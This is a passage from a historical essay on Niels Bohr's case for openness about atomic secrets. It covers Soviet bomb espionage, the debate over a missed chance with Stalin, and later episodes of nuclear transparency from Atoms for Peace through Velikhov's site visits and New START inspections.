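Bohr increasingly worked on scientific co-operation, which he knew how to organise. In the summer of 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi told a UNESCO meeting in Italy that western European countries should set up a joint laboratory for nuclear physics. The laboratory became CERN, near Geneva. The Federation of American Scientists reported Rabi's proposal on the same page as Bohr's letter. At the Open World Conference (2025) in Copenhagen, the historian Christian Joas treated CERN's founding as part of the letter's immediate context, alongside Bohr's much older commitment to international science.

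According to Oppenheimer, Bohr helped to establish CERN and then to protect it from the narrowness of "The Six" and from NATO's preoccupation with military matters. The Six were the western European countries that were forming a common market and had their own atomic organisation, Euratom. A laboratory that served The Six or NATO would have had a reason to keep some people out or some results secret.

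CERN put part of Bohr's idea into practice, but under much easier conditions. Its members were mostly on good terms already, and they did not have to show one another their weapons plants. Its success is good evidence that scientists from different countries can share an expensive machine, but it does not help much in judging whether the United States and the Soviet Union could have shared their secrets.

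Bohr also ran Nordita, a small Scandinavian institute for theoretical physics housed with his own in Copenhagen, and spoke at the first Atoms for Peace conference, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss civilian atomic energy. He visited the Soviet Union again shortly before he died on 18 November 1962. Oppenheimer recalled Bohr's pride in Denmark's only contribution to the second conference, a joint paper by an American and a Russian.

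## The Soviet bomb and the dispute over a missed chance

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded a plutonium bomb near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, with roughly the force of the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The American atomic monopoly had lasted four years. Bohr had expected the lead to be short and had wanted the United States to trade it for openness before it ended. Whether this was good advice depends on how much longer the lead could have lasted and what Stalin would have conceded in return.

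### How the forecasts turned out

In September 1944 Bush and Conant estimated that the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb. That was a little too short counted from when they wrote, but right if counted from Hiroshima. Groves's estimate of twenty years was far too long, yet Zaidi and Dafoe note that in 1948 he was still telling readers of the Saturday Evening Post that it was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". Much of the public made the opposite mistake, and in October 1947 about 60 per cent of Americans polled thought that Russia was already making atomic bombs in quantity.

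Groves did have one good argument, about uranium. The Stanford historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough. It did not find large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, in its zone of Germany, until 1946. Groves and the Acheson-Lilienthal board had assumed that rich ore was rare. But once a government badly wanted uranium, its prospectors found it in several kinds of rock.

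Stalin was also willing to spend far more than Groves imagined. In January 1946 he told Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the project, to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense, although the country had just lost some 26 million people in the war. According to official figures that Holloway cites, more than 600,000 people were involved by 1951. About half of them were searching for or mining uranium, including 200,000 in Eastern Europe. Even so, the bomb came later than 1947, the year Kurchatov had first promised it.

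### What the spies supplied

In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on a British report which said that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap, and with the German army advancing on Moscow, nobody acted on the report. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942. When Kurchatov finally saw the report, he concluded that very good physicists had written it.

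Klaus Fuchs, working at Los Alamos, made the largest known contribution. The simplest kind of bomb, which fires one piece of material into another, does not work with plutonium because of its stray neutrons. The Americans solved this by surrounding a plutonium core with explosives that squeeze it from all sides at once, a method called implosion. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to test and did not know about the problem until Fuchs told them. In June 1945 he also gave them a detailed description of the implosion bomb. Yulii Khariton, who headed the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

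Khariton's team still had to check everything because they could not be sure that Fuchs was reliable, according to a February 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. Soviet secrecy probably slowed them down as well. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from, so they admired his intuition and had to work out again what he already knew.

Fuchs was one of several Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project. Historians knew of three until Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified a fourth, the Los Alamos engineer Oscar Seborer, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

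Estimates of how much time these spies saved are fairly close. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, as reported in Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists estimated that all the spying had saved about two years, and that without it the first Soviet test would have come in the early 1950s.

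People who stood to gain credit for the Soviet bomb have disputed how much the spies mattered. After the Soviet Union collapsed, some retired intelligence officers credited their agents with the bomb, and Khariton and Smirnov replied in *The Khariton version* that Soviet physicists had made it. Vyacheslav Trubnikov, then deputy head of Russian foreign intelligence, took a middle position in *Ex-KGB*, in The Moscow Times. He said that Soviet scientists could use the stolen information only because they were already close to understanding the problem.

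The dates make two years plausible. Without Fuchs, Soviet physicists would have discovered the trouble with plutonium only when their own reactors produced some. Their experimental reactor started in December 1946 and their first production reactor in June 1948. The Americans, who made the same discovery in 1944, took about another year to test an implosion bomb. The Soviet project could have avoided implosion by using enriched uranium, but it had no weapons-grade uranium until 1951. So if American security officers had caught every spy, the monopoly might have lasted six years instead of four.

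A lucky find of uranium may have saved the Soviet project nearly as much time as Fuchs did. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague tracked down a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in the German town of Neustadt. Kurchatov later said it saved them a year in building their first reactor, which matches the lower estimate for Fuchs. This fits Bohr's view that control should rest on monitoring the materials.

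### What would have come out without spies

Soviet physicists had worked out some of the main facts for themselves. In 1941 Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated that about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. They built on a paper about critical mass that Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, had published openly. Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether he should publish it.

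Secrecy could itself reveal that a country was working on a bomb. In 1942 the physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that new papers on nuclear physics had stopped appearing in American journals. From this alone he guessed correctly that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union start its own. His letter may not have decided the matter, since Stalin also had reports from his spies.

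The most valuable fact was that a bomb would work, and the United States could not keep that secret once it used one. Before Hiroshima, Kurchatov and Beria were asking Stalin for modest increases in support for the Soviet project. Two weeks after the bombing, Stalin made the bomb the state's first priority.

The hydrogen bomb gives some idea of how the Soviet program fared when spies were of little help. Fuchs had reported on early American ideas, but these were wrong, and Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. The United States tested its first full thermonuclear device, code-named Mike, in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in November 1955. This three-year lead was shorter than the American lead in fission bombs, although by then the Soviet Union already had reactors, plants and trained staff. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that the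 fallout from Mike revealed more about the design than Fuchs could have. Security measures could not have stopped the debris from drifting, though it is easier to show that the debris contained this information than that Soviet scientists extracted it.

An extra two years of American monopoly might still have been valuable. North Korea attacked the South ten months after the Soviet test, with Stalin's consent, and the Federation of American Scientists thought it conceivable that he would have held back longer without a bomb. But Stalin had blockaded Berlin in 1948, when only the Americans had one. Holloway thinks Stalin's policy was to show that the bomb could not intimidate him, so that the Americans would gain nothing from it.

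### Bohr's Soviet visitor

By the autumn of 1945 Bohr was back in Copenhagen and unhappy with newspaper coverage of the bomb. In a message of 7 November that Wellerstein quotes, the British diplomat Roger Makins told Groves that Bohr could not understand the fuss about "secrets". Bohr thought the Soviet government already knew everything essential and that the Americans were ahead only in production. A week later Beria's men came to ask Bohr questions.

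Bohr had reason to be careful, because in September the British had passed on an unconfirmed report that the Russians planned to kidnap him from Bornholm, a Danish island that Soviet troops were occupying. According to Physics World's *Secret files reveal plan to kidnap Bohr*, he doubted anyone would bother, since his knowledge was incomplete, but promised not to go there.

Beria chose Yakov Terletsky, a Moscow physicist who had spent less than a week learning about nuclear matters. An expert's questions might have shown Bohr how much the Soviets already knew. Terletsky travelled with a colonel and an interpreter, on the pretext of looking for laboratory equipment that the Germans had stolen. Bohr told Danish and British intelligence about the approach before he invited Terletsky to his institute, and his son Aage sat in when they met.

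The Soviet record, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *The Interrogation of Niels Bohr* (1945), contains 22 questions, which Kurchatov and other scientists had prepared in Moscow, and the answers Bohr gave on 14 and 16 November. Bohr warned at the start that he had done no engineering work and had never seen a production plant. Wellerstein compared several of the answers with the Smyth Report and found almost nothing new in them:

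| Subject | Bohr's answer | How it compares with what was public |
|---|---|---|
| Separating uranium-235 | The Americans use both diffusion and magnetic separation, and combine them | Already in the Smyth Report |
| Neutrons released per fission | More than two; he would not give a figure | Smyth gave a range of one to three |
| Waste products that slow a reactor | They occur, but the Americans do not stop specially to remove them | Smyth's first edition mentioned the problem; Groves cut it from later ones |
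| What the bombs contained | He did not know, but evidently plutonium or uranium-235 | Less than Bohr almost certainly knew |
| A much more powerful "super-bomb" | Probably unreal | Wrong, and perhaps deliberately misleading |
| Compressing the material in the explosion | "There is no need for this" | Wrong for the Nagasaki bomb, if he understood the question |

Bohr's answer about the number of neutrons is the most telling. He told Terletsky that the exact figure did not matter, although a designer needs it to calculate a critical mass and Bohr certainly knew it.

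Bohr talked much more freely when Terletsky asked about defence against the bomb. He said the only defence was international control. Any country without the secret could soon discover it independently, and then either reason would win or there would be a devastating war. Beria, the head of the secret police, sent the answers to Stalin, whom Bohr had wanted Roosevelt to approach. But Bohr's argument reached Stalin as the product of an intelligence operation, with no government's offer behind it. Bohr had once suggested that scientists might sound out old friends abroad on behalf of their governments. Beria had taken a similar approach when he pressed Kapitza to give Terletsky a letter of introduction.

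Kurchatov wrote a polite evaluation, saying that Bohr's answer on separating uranium had satisfied the colleague who asked and that one remark deserved theoretical study. Wellerstein suspects that Kurchatov was trying to keep Beria happy with everyone involved. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* takes the evaluation at face value and argues that Bohr supplied the missing information for the bomb. This is hard to believe, because Fuchs had described the whole device five months earlier. The article also makes other unreliable claims, such as that Einstein served on a committee about whether to use the bomb against Japan.

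### The accusation of 1994

Pavel Sudoplatov, who had run the department that sent Terletsky, made a more serious charge in his memoir *Special Tasks* (1994), written with his son and the American journalists Jerrold and Leona Schecter. According to The New York Review of Books that year, he accused Oppenheimer, Fermi and Szilard of giving the Soviet Union vital information, with Bohr's encouragement. Time's *Did Oppenheimer Really Help Moscow* summarised the book's account of Terletsky's visit, in which Terletsky supposedly said that a Soviet reactor would not work and Bohr showed him what was wrong with it.

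There was no such reactor in November 1945. The first one started more than a year later, and veterans of the project said they had no trouble starting it. Aage Bohr, who had been in the room, denied that his father had given away any secrets. Beria's report to Stalin, which Sudoplatov himself had prepared, does not mention a reactor problem. The Schecters answered that Kurchatov had considered the material valuable. In a reply in The New York Review of Books in September 1994, Thomas Powers pointed out that Terletsky's own long account of the visit describes only general answers. Bohr's parting gift was a copy of the Smyth Report, which anyone could buy. The FBI cleared all four scientists in May 1995 after reviewing its classified files, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995).

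One part of Terletsky's testimony is harder to dismiss, because the Federation of American Scientists took it seriously even while defending Bohr against the spying charge. Terletsky recalled Bohr saying that all countries should have the bomb, Russia next, because only this would guarantee that nobody used it. If Bohr thought so, he had given up on his own proposal. But according to the record made at the time, he called international control the only defence and warned that the spread of the bomb might end in a devastating war. Bohr predicted that other countries would get the bomb, and Terletsky may have remembered this as a wish that they should.

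### Could Stalin have agreed?

People arguing about Bohr often conflate three claims: that an early approach to Stalin would have prevented the arms race, that it would have slowed the race, and that trying it would have done little harm. Someone can accept the third claim and reject the first two.

Historians who think the Americans missed a chance, among them Martin Sherwin in *A World Destroyed* (1975) and McGeorge Bundy in *Danger and Survival* (1988), place it before Hiroshima. Soviet records available since then support them on one important point, which is that Stalin had very little to give up. Holloway estimates that the whole Soviet project employed at most about a thousand people in early 1945. In May, Beria and Kurchatov asked for another 400 for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. The project had no reactor and hardly any uranium. Bohr had warned in March that an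 offer would look like coercion once competing efforts were well advanced, and the Soviet effort had not yet reached that stage.

On this view, Stalin's later behaviour shows how he responded to Hiroshima and a year of silence. According to Holloway, Washington and Moscow had no substantive discussion about the bomb between August 1945 and the opening of the UN talks the following June. After Hiroshima, Stalin told Kurchatov and others that the balance of power had been destroyed. That belief might have made him harder to deal with in 1946 than he would have been in 1944, and nobody can rule out that he would have responded differently if he had been approached then.

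The case against a missed chance begins with Stalin's reason for wanting the bomb. He thought the Soviet Union had to be ready for another world war, which he expected in twenty or thirty years, after Germany and Japan had recovered. He did not expect the Americans to attack soon, and an American promise of openness would have done little to ease his concern about a later war. Bohr hoped Stalin would see the bomb as a danger shared by all the allies, but Holloway finds it very hard to imagine Stalin thinking that way, and adds that Truman did not either. Holloway has said that he began his book "very much of the Niels Bohr view" and ended up rejecting it.

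The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, Zaidi and Dafoe's main sources here, describe Stalin as fully committed to a bomb after August 1945. They also find that he saw scientific exchange as a way to extract knowledge from the Americans. Zaidi and Dafoe add that he opposed letting foreign missions into the country to inspect or monitor anything. This was a further obstacle, because an open world would have needed many such missions.

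In November 1946 Stalin's foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, cabled him that the Americans were criticising Soviet disarmament proposals for leaving out international control. Molotov suggested adding permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, and Stalin agreed two days later. Holloway, who analysed these cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, thinks they show close attention to the Soviet position at the United Nations but no belief that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet government had by then been building its bomb at full speed for over a year, which supports his reading.

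Andrei Gromyko, who had negotiated for the Soviet side, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Gromyko's certainty is strong evidence against Bohr, but the reason he gave might not have held if the United States had made an offer that Stalin believed.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of international control "overdetermined", meaning that it had enough causes that removing any one would not have prevented it. They think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union content with junior status, equal military power on both sides, or policymakers who cared much more about the distant future. One historian they cite speculates that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945.

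This judgement is convincing for 1945 and 1946, the period Zaidi and Dafoe mostly examine. It is less convincing for 1944, when the Soviet project was tiny and the alliance was still working. They also acknowledge that historians have done much less work on the Soviet side. But Stalin's distrust of foreigners was much older than the bomb, as Kapitza and Landau had found out. He was very unlikely to open his factories to prevent an arms race he did not greatly fear.

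### Could an approach have slowed him down?

Stalin had known about the American project for years without giving the Soviet one much money. Three Soviet officials who were at Potsdam recalled that after Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon, Stalin talked of hurrying the Soviet work along. Yet he ordered the crash programme only on 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima. If the destruction of a city persuaded him to speed up, an earlier conversation would not have helped much unless it had also changed how the Americans used the bomb, which Bohr had not made a condition.

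A conversation could have led to a freeze on bomb work, such as the one Stimson proposed in September 1945. The freeze would have begun before the Soviet project had a reactor. Stalin could have cheated for a while in Kurchatov's laboratory, but a mining operation with 200,000 workers in Eastern Europe would have been hard to hide from inspectors. The freeze would still have depended on Stalin letting the inspectors in, so most of the evidence that the race could not have been prevented also counts against a reliable freeze.

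Frankness might still have made the race less bitter. Holloway thinks that some of the bomb's "poisonous legacy" for relations between the two countries might have been milder if Truman had told Stalin about the bomb at Potsdam, even though Stalin already knew about it. Less suspicion might have meant smaller arsenals later. No document can settle this, and Holloway is unsure, because Stalin might have taken even a friendly announcement as a threat from a country that had a weapon he lacked.

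### What trying would have cost

The best-supported claim is that an attempt would have risked little, provided it was limited to political disclosure. Before Potsdam, Soviet intelligence had already reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb around 10 July and expected a yield of 5 kilotons. An envoy who said that such a bomb existed, but refused to say how it worked, would have given Stalin no technical help. Explaining implosion, however, would have saved Soviet physicists the year or two that Fuchs saved them.

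If Roosevelt's envoy had told Stalin in 1944 that the bomb was real and nearly ready, he would have confirmed what Soviet spies were reporting, a drawback that opponents of disclosure could not have known about. Beria had suspected that his agents' reports from Britain were a trap, and Soviet work remained slow partly because the government had more urgent things to do. With this confirmation, Stalin might have given Kurchatov more people a year earlier. But Soviet industry was still supplying the war against Germany and had almost no uranium, so disclosure would probably have shortened the American monopoly by some months at most.

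The other risks were a diplomatic quarrel with Stalin if he asked for the designs, or with Britain if it had not consented. Truman took the first risk anyway when he spoke to Stalin at Potsdam, but he said so little that he gained very little. Despite his doubts about Bohr, Holloway thinks Truman should have followed the Interim Committee's advice and told Stalin that the two countries must discuss how to handle the weapon after the war.

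Oppenheimer reached a similar position through different reasoning. Despite his doubts about Stalin, he wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1964 that if Americans had acted wisely and discreetly on Bohr's advice, they might have lost their "delusions about the effectiveness of secrecy" and their sense of omnipotence, a benefit that did not depend on Stalin's answer.

The delusions were real, but it is less clear that a failed approach to Stalin would have corrected them. Bush, Conant and Stimson did not share them, and Groves already had most of the facts. The discreet approach Bohr wanted would also have stayed secret from the public, at least at first. If Stalin had refused in private, the few people who knew might have learned that the Americans could not bargain their way out of an arms race, or decided that they had been right to keep the secret.

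## Partial openness between the nuclear powers since 1953

No government has tried all of Bohr's open world proposal, but from 1953 the nuclear powers tried parts of it. They published reactor science, let rivals into a few secret sites and photographed many others from space. These episodes allow only a rough test of Bohr's claim that openness builds trust, because other things were always changing at the same time.

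### Candour at home

By 1953 Oppenheimer no longer expected an early agreement with Moscow, so he proposed a step the United States could take alone. In a lecture on 17 February 1953, reprinted in *The Open Mind* (Oppenheimer, 1955), he urged officials to be candid with the American people and their allies. He wanted the government to publish the likely effects of its atomic weapons, roughly how many it had, how fast this was changing, and what it knew about the Soviet effort.

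He could not give the figures himself, but he offered a personal guess that the Soviet Union was about four years behind and had worked on perhaps half the American scale. He took little comfort from this, because America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth. He compared the two powers to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life.

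Oppenheimer's main complaint was that secrecy made Americans reason poorly about their own defence. Truman, just out of office, had publicly doubted the evidence for the Soviet bomb, although officials had briefed him on it. General Groves, who no longer had access to that evidence, had also publicly doubted it. An air defence officer had said that the policy was to protect the bombers but not really the country, because that was too big a job. Oppenheimer thought people made such mistakes when the facts were too secret to discuss. He answered the objection that publication would help the enemy by saying that the enemy already had this information, and that this was "good for the peace of the world".

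This was political disclosure without the bargain Bohr had wanted, because the Soviet government did not have to agree to anything or give anything in return. Oppenheimer left it to officials to decide whether to talk to Moscow.

President Eisenhower read a report recommending "a policy of candor" less than a month after taking office, according to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, a web history of the physicist's security case. The report came from a State Department panel that Oppenheimer chaired. Officials then planned what they called Operation Candor. *The Cabinet*, a 1953 press report, describes plans for a presidential speech revealing secret information about the American and Soviet atomic positions, followed by other speeches on the need for allies, foreign bases and military preparedness. By this stage the plan looked partly like a campaign for existing government policies.

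Eisenhower included only a little of this in the speech he finally gave at the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He said that the United States had carried out 42 test explosions and that its stockpile had many times the explosive power of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War. He did not say how many bombs the stockpile held, and no American government published its current size until 2010. Two weeks after the speech, officials told Oppenheimer that they had suspended his access to atomic secrets.

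### Atoms for Peace

Most people remember the speech for a different proposal, Atoms for Peace. Eisenhower suggested that governments give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would put it to peaceful use. This proposal led to the IAEA, founded in 1957. In 1954 Congress changed the Atomic Energy Act to let the United States share reactor technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons.

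In August 1955 the United Nations held a large conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The Americans brought a small working reactor and let visitors look down into it. Physicists from both blocs compared their secret measurements of how readily uranium and plutonium nuclei capture neutrons, and found that the numbers were nearly the same. Oppenheimer later wrote in The New York Review of Books that the conference had begun to erode "formidable barriers to communication".

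He was right about the scientists, some of whom stayed in touch for decades. But it is hard to find much effect on governments, which went on building bombs as fast as before. Their rivals already knew most of what they released, so releasing it was weak evidence of good intentions. The disclosure was technical, and in its early years came with very little access for inspectors.

### India's test of 1974

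India used civilian nuclear assistance from Canada and the United States to build a nuclear explosive. In 1956 Canada agreed to build a research reactor for India at Trombay, near Bombay, and the United States supplied the heavy water, which slows neutrons enough for a reactor to run on natural uranium. India promised both countries that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but neither obtained the right to inspect it. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel at its own plant, using a chemical process that the United States had developed for its weapons programme and made public in the 1950s. American laboratories also trained more than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers. On 18 May 1974 India set off a plutonium device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful explosion.

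This was foreseeable. The Acheson-Lilienthal board had pointed out in 1946 that peaceful reactors could also aid weapons programs, and Oppenheimer added in a lecture that May that physics learned for one purpose would help with the other.

Scholars disagree about how much Atoms for Peace contributed to such programmes. Leonard Weiss, who helped write the American non-proliferation law of 1978, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2003 that it had clearly sped up the spread of weapons. George Perkovich, in *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999), gave more weight to Indian politics and to Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded India's atomic programme and presided at Geneva. In Perkovich's account, Bhabha wanted the option of a bomb from early on, and China's first test in 1964 strengthened his position.

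Studies of many countries have not settled the matter either. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they felt threatened. Nicholas Miller argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that civilian programmes increase a country's technical ability but make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more damaging.

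In India's case the reactor and the heavy water probably mattered more than anything published at Geneva. India's chemists could have worked out how to extract plutonium, given time, but they needed irradiated fuel to extract it from. This fits Bohr's view that control should rest on the materials, but not the hope that technical disclosure is a safe first step. Bohr had wanted inspection to accompany disclosure, whereas Canada and the United States relied on a promise, much as Gromyko's 1946 plan would have done for weapons.

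### Open Skies and the satellites

Eisenhower made a bolder offer at a summit in Geneva in July 1955, a few weeks before the scientists met there. He proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete plans of their military establishments and let each other inspect them by aerial photography. This proposal, known as Open Skies, was close to the offer Bohr had wanted Marshall to make in 1948.

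Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, rejected the idea and called it espionage. He had reason to hide that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range bombers than many Americans feared. He also had less to gain, since so much about American bases was already public. Eisenhower won praise in the West, but Khrushchev did not visibly suffer the consequences that Bohr had expected from a refusal.

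The Americans took the photographs anyway, flying U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union from 1956 until a Soviet missile brought one down in May 1960. That August an American satellite returned its first film. Some American forecasts had predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. In September 1961, with the help of satellite pictures, American intelligence put the number at between 10 and 25.

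President Lyndon Johnson told an audience in 1967 that satellite photography had shown how wrong the earlier guesses were, and admitted, "We were building things that we didn't need to build." His admission is some of the best evidence for Bohr's diagnosis of the arms race.

But better information did not end the arms race. The Kennedy administration knew by late 1961 how few missiles the Soviet Union had, but went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then expanded its own arsenal to catch up. The combined arsenals did not peak until 1986, a quarter of a century after the first satellite pictures. Such pictures can show how many missile silos a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries or what the government intends to do with them.

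Satellites made some agreements possible. The arms treaty of 1972 limited missile launchers rather than warheads, largely because each side could count the other's launchers from above. The two governments also agreed to tolerate this surveillance. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined a database of 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. They found ten clauses that forbid interfering with such surveillance and seven that forbid hiding things from it, all in bilateral treaties.

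Bohr had not foreseen that each side would get a partial view of the other without permission, and that they would make treaties about what they could both already see. The treaties therefore needed little trust, and they did not build much. By the early 1980s relations were at their worst since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

### Velikhov's openings

The episode that Bohr's admirers cite most often began at a conference for his hundredth birthday in Copenhagen in October 1985. There Evgeny Velikhov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that the Soviet Union would let foreigners set up seismometers around its main nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. Velikhov, a fusion physicist, was a close adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader that March. In August Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the Americans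 to do the same.

Disagreement over inspection had blocked a full test ban for more than twenty years. The treaty of 1963 left underground tests legal because the Americans demanded inspections on Soviet soil and the Soviet government would not allow enough of them. American opponents of a ban also claimed that the Soviet Union could muffle a test 300-fold by setting it off in a huge cavern. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) explains how better instruments helped to answer this claim. Earthquakes and explosions are easier to tell apart at higher frequencies than seismologists normally used. In 1979 an array in Norway picked out a half-kiloton test in Kazakhstan, thousands of kilometres away, at frequencies where a distant earthquake did not drown it out. Stations close to the test site could do better still.

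In May 1986 Velikhov signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, after a weekend of seeking government approval. American seismologists arrived with their equipment on 9 July and began setting up three stations. They used chemical explosions to measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves, information needed to judge the size of a nuclear test.

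Velikhov went on to arrange visits to other secret sites, often with members of Congress and journalists in the party. All of them gave inspection access, though only to places the Soviet government had chosen:

| Opening | What Americans had suspected | What the visitors learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1987 | The radar would guide missile interceptors, which a treaty of 1972 restricted | It stood in a forbidden place, but had no protection against nearby explosions and too long a wavelength for that job | In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and began to demolish it |
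| Cruiser *Slava* on the Black Sea, July 1989 | Nobody could detect a warhead on a ship without intruding on it | A helicopter with a Soviet detector picked up neutrons from the ship's warheads 70 metres away | In 1991 both countries took such missiles off their ships, without a treaty |
| Ozersk plutonium reactors, July 1989 | The Soviet Union was still making large amounts of bomb material | It had begun to shut the reactors down | In 1994 the two countries agreed to stop producing plutonium for weapons |
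| Sary Shagan laser site, July 1989 | The lasers belonged to a secret missile defence programme | They were weak, and their operators had failed to detect a reflection even from a satellite fitted with a reflector | The Pentagon's claim lost its credibility |

The visits to the radar and the lasers are especially useful evidence because the visitors could check a specific American fear. At Krasnoyarsk they confirmed that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty but found the breach less dangerous than Washington had thought. At Sary Shagan they found that the Pentagon had been wrong about the lasers. In both cases secrecy had led Americans to assume the worst, as Bohr would have expected.

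The Black Sea experiment was a small test of the trade-off between transparency and security. American officials had said that checking warheads would be too intrusive, and Yulii Khariton, a veteran Soviet weapons designer, objected to showing foreigners a real one. The physicists measured the warhead's radiation without opening it. Soviet physicists later let slip that they had already flown their helicopter detector over American ships without asking.

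Secrecy about the size of stockpiles remained a problem. When Congress ordered a study of how to verify that warheads had been dismantled, the Department of Energy questioned its value because the United States did not know how many warheads the Soviet Union had. Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland worked out a partial remedy. Neutrons slowly change trace elements in a reactor's graphite, so inspectors can estimate from a sample how much plutonium the reactor has made over its lifetime. The method works, but no agreement has yet used it.

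### Did openness produce the trust?

At the Open World Conference, von Hippel said the effect of these openings showed that "Bohr was right" to think serious disarmament needs trust and trust needs openness. He took part in nearly all of them, so he has first-hand knowledge of them but also a stake in their importance.

The order of events suggests that a change of Soviet policy came first. Gorbachev took power in March 1985, stopped testing in August and admitted the seismologists in July 1986. Von Hippel and Kurokawa (2021), in *Citizen Scientist*, describe nuclear openness as part of a larger effort to reform the Soviet Union and bring it into the world economy. Physics Today wrote in November 1989 that Gorbachev's rise and his policy of glasnost, or openness, had made freer exchanges possible. The exchanges were still precarious. According to *An appreciation*, an obituary of Velikhov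 by von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), there was strong opposition in the Politburo to opening the test site without a matching American concession, but the seismologists moved so fast that they were already taking measurements.

Trust between scientists did help to prepare the ground, as Bohr had told Roosevelt it might. Velikhov had formed a committee of Soviet scientists in 1983, two years before Gorbachev took power. In an interview with Spencer (1995), *von Hippel, Frank and Sakharov, Andrei*, von Hippel said that Velikhov formed it out of alarm at President Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. The committee and its American counterparts had been visiting one another since November 1983. When Gorbachev came to power and wanted ideas about ending the arms race, the scientists had some ready, but they had been able to do little before then.

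So Gorbachev's policy produced the openness, and it may also have produced most of the trust directly. In 1988 he announced that he would withdraw 5,000 tanks and other offensive weapons from Eastern Europe, and the next year he let its communist governments fall. These steps would have reassured the West even if no American had seen the Krasnoyarsk radar. Von Hippel and his co-authors themselves credit the end of the Cold War to Gorbachev's pursuit of disarmament and his freeing of Eastern Europe.

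The openings still had some effect of their own, most clearly in Congress. On 8 August 1986, a month after the seismologists arrived, Representative Edward Markey held up their first seismogram on the floor of the House. The House then voted to stop American tests above one kiloton for a year, provided the Soviet Union also held off. The House was already receptive, having urged Reagan that February to resume talks on a test ban. Reagan did not join the moratorium, and the Senate took six more years to agree to a halt, by which time the Soviet Union no longer existed. The halt helped to make possible the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is still not in force, although every nuclear power except North Korea has observed it since 1998.

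Bohr had expected the United States to make the first offer of openness, and public opinion to press the Soviet Union to respond. In 1986 the Soviet Union moved first instead, and the pressure to respond fell on the United States, where voters and legislators could act on what they saw. Soviet seismologists did not get to Nevada until 1988.

Free speech inside the Soviet Union also affected arms negotiations, and it came closer to Bohr's larger idea than any inspection did. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, returned from internal exile in time for a forum in Moscow in February 1987. Soviet negotiators were then refusing deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless the Americans limited missile defence. Sakharov argued in public that a shield in space would be as useless as the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. Velikhov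 and others had told Gorbachev the same thing in private. Von Hippel and colleagues think the public argument, which nobody could rebut, helped persuade the Politburo to drop the condition.

On balance, the openings made a change of policy believable. Gorbachev could deny having a secret laser weapon, but Americans had good reason to believe him once they had seen the lasers. This supports Bohr's claim that concessions reveal sincerity, but gives much less support to his hope that an offer of openness could make a hostile government sincere.

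### From inspections to silence

Later treaties made inspections routine. Under the 1987 treaty that abolished medium-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and monitored what left it. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. In a brief, the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, counts 18 inspections a year and hundreds of notifications about where missiles and bombers were. It credits them with building confidence and predictability while other relations between the two countries worsened. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* quotes Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, as saying that American deployments had been "laid bare to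 the other side" for many years.

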